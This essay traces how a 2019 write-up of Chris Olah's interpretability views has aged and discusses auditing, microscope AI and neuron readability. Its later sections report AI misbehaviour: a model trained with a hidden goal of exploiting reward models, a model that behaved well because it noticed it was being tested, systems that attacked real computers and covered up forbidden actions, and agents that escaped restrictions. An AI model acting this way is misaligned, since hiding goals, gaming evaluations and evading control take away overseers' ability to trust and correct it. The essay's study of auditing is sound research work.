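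But a transcript doesn't remove the interviewer's influence. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts warned Shah that she was about to put words in his mouth, explained his view about interpretable neurons and asked whether that seemed right. Shah said it did, then added that he wasn't sure he would tie the idea to the network's architecture, as she had. If he had stopped at his first answer, the transcript would have presented her version as his view. A month later, Bergal's *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019) used a similar format, with seven short statements of where Christiano disagreed with MIRI and a link to the full transcript.

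The document most similar to Hubinger's post is *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a set of questions and answers about Christiano's plan for building powerful AI assistants that stay under human control. Zhu wrote that, unless otherwise stated, the FAQ presented "my own views of Paul's views". Zhu had been very confused about the plan and had asked Christiano to clarify it many times. According to a later note, Christiano had no major disagreements with the text and endorsed it as a reasonable representation, although he might have expressed many small points differently. Earlier drafts contained serious errors, according to the same note, and Christiano asked Zhu to correct them.

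That disclosure is more informative than a simple endorsement because it shows that a careful and sympathetic writer with repeated access to the subject still got important things wrong, and that the subject was willing to object. Hubinger's readers know that Olah approved the result but not what, if anything, he had to correct first. Zhu also admits in two places that he is still confused about details of the plan, so readers know where his understanding is incomplete.

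Nate Soares of MIRI did far less checking. In a 2022 post, he argued that most alignment plans miss the hardest part of the problem, using dialogues he wrote between himself and "imaginary" versions of other researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. In a footnote, he said he had shown a few of the dialogues to the people concerned, but this had delayed the post, so he skipped this step for most of the others and hoped the comments would correct any mistakes.

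Soares handled the section on Stuart Armstrong differently. He couldn't understand Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he showed a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. At their request, he replaced his paraphrases with quotations. Hubinger was among the people Soares paraphrased, based on a recent conversation. Soares has an imaginary Hubinger propose finding a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, then publishing it for everyone to use. Soares objects that this assumes the hard part is solved, but concedes that he may not understand the proposal yet.

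The comments did correct some mistakes. The imaginary version of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says he is mostly working on a descriptive account of human values. The real Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on this, and that it was "just a thing which came up in conversation with Eliezer that one time", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Christiano objected at length to the account of his own group's work. He then objected to Wentworth's summary of his reply, which took "concrete" to mean "formalized". After Christiano explained what he had meant, Wentworth accepted most of the explanation. Comments can correct a bad paraphrase, but only when the person being paraphrased reads it and has time to answer, and only for readers who reach the comments.

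### How often people misreport printed sources

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers misreport one another's conversations. Good figures exist for an easier task, citing a published medical article correctly. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. "Quotation" here means any claim an author supports with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

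They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors, in which the source doesn't support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of all quotations. In one early example, authors made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate varied widely between studies but showed no improvement since the 1980s.

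Jergas and Baethge's earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), was higher, at 25.4% for total errors and 11.9% for major errors, mostly because they divided errors by the number of references. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, so this method exaggerates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies using an estimated number of quotations, they got 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, a 2017 review that also counted by quotation, found 14.5%.

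If these rates applied to the forty or so statements that Hubinger attributes to Olah, about seven would be wrong, three of them seriously. The comparison is loose. Medical authors rarely ask the people they cite to check the wording, whereas Hubinger consulted Olah repeatedly, which should have removed many errors. But he was working from conversation, where people are vaguer than in print and memory can fail.

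The medical studies also found that about 5% of quotations were secondary, meaning that the author cited an article which was itself reporting someone else's finding. Many researchers count these as errors, partly because they are often inaccurate. Citing Hubinger for what Olah thinks is much the same. A doctor who doubts a secondary quotation can look up the original article, but only Hubinger and Olah can check the post against what Olah said.

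## What the field gained and how the recorded views have aged

Readers kept using Hubinger's post long after discussion in the comments had ended. Moderators curated it, recommending it to the site's readers. It then entered a vote on the best posts of 2019 at LessWrong, the larger forum where Alignment Forum posts also appear. The site's *2019 Review* reports that 88 people voted on 116 posts. The write-up missed the top 15, while *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger co-wrote, came second. The moderators used the vote to help choose essays for a four-volume book, *The Engines of Cognition*, and put the write-up in the volume *Trust*.

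AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, linked to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in the curriculum it published in October 2021. About 90 forum posts and comments link to the post, counting cross-posts separately. One of the latest, from February 2026, is about testing auditing methods. The one with the most votes is a 2023 critique of interpretability research called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

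Unlike the links, a comment under the post shows that it changed a reader's mind. The commenter wrote that they hadn't encountered this approach to safety before and probably wouldn't have without Hubinger's effort. The post had made them think interpretability was much more important for alignment, and they were considering working on it.

Rohin Shah had reached a similar view without knowing Olah's, but he had little beyond intuition to support his expectation that stronger systems would be easier to interpret. Olah had spent years looking inside networks of different strengths and could have given him some evidence, but he hadn't published it.

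William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave the write-up a "Meh", the lowest of his three grades, in his *Review of The Engines of Cognition* (2022). Only two other essays in its volume got that grade. He complained that essays on AI safety contain a lot of talk but little substance, and told people with ideas to "TRY THEM OUT" and come back with results. He also got the essay's title wrong, calling it "Chris Olaf's Views on AI Safety". He wondered whether the fault was his own, since he was from outside the field and was giving AI essays low marks.

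Olah's team had been testing its ideas all along, and by 2022 it had published much of the work. But Gasarch was reviewing a book, and the essay he read reported intentions and almost no results. His reaction is a fair warning that a write-up of someone's strategy interests people who already care what that person thinks but gives others little reason to start caring.

### How much was due to the post

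Olah's team published *Zoom In*, the first of its *Circuits* articles, in March 2020, four months after the post. Anyone who became interested in interpretability after that could have been drawn to it by the research itself rather than by the post. Hubinger later added a note to the post that directs readers to *Circuits* for Olah's current work.

The post's own contribution is easier to see in the parts of Olah's thinking that *Circuits* didn't cover, such as microscope AI and the auditing game. Hubinger did much to spread both ideas. He included microscope AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), and in *Automating Auditing* (2021) he proposed getting language models to play the auditor. Later he and Olah both worked at Anthropic, where they could influence colleagues directly. The post probably helped people outside those circles most, because they had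 no other way to learn what Olah thought.

### Auditing

Daniel Filan asked in his review how auditors had fared in the auditing game since 2019. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a March 2025 Anthropic paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Olah and Hubinger, gave a substantial answer. The researchers trained a language model to have the general goal of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and had no access to its internals or training data.

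The 2025 teams' success is good evidence that audits can work, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The 2019 game allowed the auditor only interpretability tools. The 2025 teams could also provoke the model into revealing behaviour and search its training data, so their success doesn't show how far they would have got with interpretability tools alone.

A more practical test came when Anthropic audited its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described the audit in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to noticing a test and subtracted it while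 the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%.

Here interpretability researchers repaired an audit that had stopped working, which is close to what Olah had hoped for. But they did it with very little understanding of the model, whereas in 2019 Olah had expected to need something like a full translation of the network into readable code. They found the direction by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as much more elaborate tools. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, though, so researchers have to check that the intervention didn't itself cause the extra bad behaviour.

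By late 2026, auditors also had real incidents to explain. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Auditing, the first of the four uses Olah listed, has therefore held up best.

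### Microscope AI

Filan was less convinced by microscope AI, and suggested Go as a test. Strong Go programs had been publicly available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching their moves, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything about Go by looking inside the programs.

Researchers have since done this for chess. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched the internals of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, for strategic concepts. They kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the researchers used positions that AlphaZero could solve and the grandmasters couldn't. The players attempted some puzzles,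 studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts.

The grandmasters did better on the new puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. It is hard to judge how fully they understood those ideas, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Because the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison of four players' scores, some of the gain could also have come from practice.

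Still, this fits Olah's 2019 guess that people could learn AlphaGo Zero's concepts with effort. The study also shows that the microscope remains far off. Even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, nobody could translate the concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. Newsroom America reports that Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer follow. He hopes that other tools, perhaps AI ones, will be able to break such solutions into manageable pieces.

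Olah's less hopeful prediction, that agents would outcompete microscopes, has held up better. Developers went on to build agents in large numbers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), by the summer of 2026 groups of agents from leading companies had escaped their restrictions and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing.

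### The curve

Olah had based the curve's upward slope on a handful of vision models, ending with InceptionV1. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the slope continued. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. If people can guess correctly, the unit responds to something they can recognise. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models.

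"Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models" found that neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some were harder. On this measure, the rise in interpretability that Olah described stopped at InceptionV1, the last model in his comparison.

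Language models looked even harder to interpret, because many of their neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. If that is right, researchers cannot understand a network by inspecting one neuron at a time, the method Olah had proposed in 2019. They first have to break the network's activity into separate concepts, usually by training a second model called a sparse autoencoder.

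In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's closest collaborators from 2019, said that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. When the Clarity team first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He blames the old result on the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools, which made the neurons seem even harder to interpret than they were.

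Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. This bears on Olah's explanation for the dip in the curve, that middling models lack the capacity for proper concepts. The concepts in Cammarata's small networks were coarser but not confused. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each. If Cammarata is right, the curve has no dip for networks of this kind, and the confusion Olah saw came from faults that engineers have since learned to fix.

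Some of the evidence Cammarata reinterprets came from his own work with Olah. In 2019 they found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they presented it in *Zoom In* as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car feature there. He also has a simpler explanation for a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which is that it detects a V shape they share.

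His figures for language models are more tentative. Cammarata treats each neuron as having two poles, positive and negative, and estimates that about 90% of poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. But the new percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on how one job is defined. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

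Other researchers disputed how much the work changes. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, Newsroom America reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

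Hilton and Cammarata could both be right about the numbers, because someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know what a model will do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured part of this gap in 23 open models. The test keeps only the most active neurons on for each token, or piece of text, and finds how many the model needs to predict almost as well as before. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 family needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needs 21.5%, but the largest is so much bigger that it needs about twenty times as many neurons in total. Larger models therefore look easier to understand by share, while anyone tracing a single prediction through one has far more neurons to examine.

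Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to keep neurons fairly separate because overlaps would cause too much noise in their calculations. She still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the channel through which layers pass information to one another. So even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers might need other methods to study the residual stream.

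Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks to acquire Goodfire or form a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This is a reason for other groups to repeat the retraining experiment, which should take fairly little compute on a network from 2014. Running Zimmermann's test on the retrained network would also help. Cammarata says that later changes to architecture made networks easier to read, but Zimmermann's participants found none of the newer networks easier than the old one, and these findings need to be reconciled.

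### Reforming the field

Olah had hoped that *Distill* would help turn machine learning into a field that studies its models. In July 2021 the journal's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They were volunteers who had struggled with burnout, and they had come to doubt that a journal served authors better than self-publishing online. *Distill* has not resumed regular publication, and Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website.

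Interpretability grew anyway. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says the field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from at least a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. This growth is a large part of what Olah wanted. It didn't need a journal to act as an adapter, though *Distill* may have helped early on by showing what such research could look like.

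Efforts to design models to be interpretable have made less progress. Google DeepMind's team sees some, but no sign that the methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

The same team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from the autoencoders' readable concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders also leave out part of what the network computes, and that error shows no sign of going away. They were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team now picks a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges its progress by whether the problem gets solved. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering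 could work with enough time.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly about urgency, such as the recent incidents and the growing amount of reasoning that models don't write down, so the team may think that full understanding is possible but will take too long.

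### A 2019 text in the present tense

None of these sources shows whether Olah has changed his mind. He leads interpretability research at Anthropic, but Lindsey wrote the statement about the team's priorities, and Nanda and his colleagues wrote the other one about theirs. Olah signed neither, and he might agree with all of Lindsey's update and still believe, as he did in 2019, that people could one day read a whole network. Cammarata's essay gives one former collaborator's view of work they did together.

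The write-up is misleading on this point, though nobody has shown that it was inaccurate. Its title has no date, and nearly every sentence is in the present tense. It says that Olah leads the Clarity team at OpenAI, which stopped being true in December 2020. When AGI Safety Fundamentals linked to the post ten months later, a student who followed the link would have got Olah's employer wrong. The student could have caught that mistake by looking him up, but had no such way to check whether he still believed in the curve.

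Olah's approval makes the problem worse, because he vouched for an account of his "present views" and people who cite the post can easily mention his approval without saying when he gave it. If he changes his mind, he can't revise the post or add a note at the top, as he could with his own essay. Hubinger would have to make the correction, and he would first have to learn that the view had changed.

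The evidence has moved in both directions since then. Citing the post in 2024 for the claim that researchers could understand a network by inspecting every neuron would have credited Olah with a view that his own later work had made hard to hold. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023, he wrote that his team was concentrating on superposition, which the 2019 post never mentions. Cammarata's experiments made the claim look more plausible again by the end of 2026. Readers can't tell from "Olah believes" which of these discoveries he knew about, whereas "In 2019 Olah believed" is still correct and lets them know to look for something newer.
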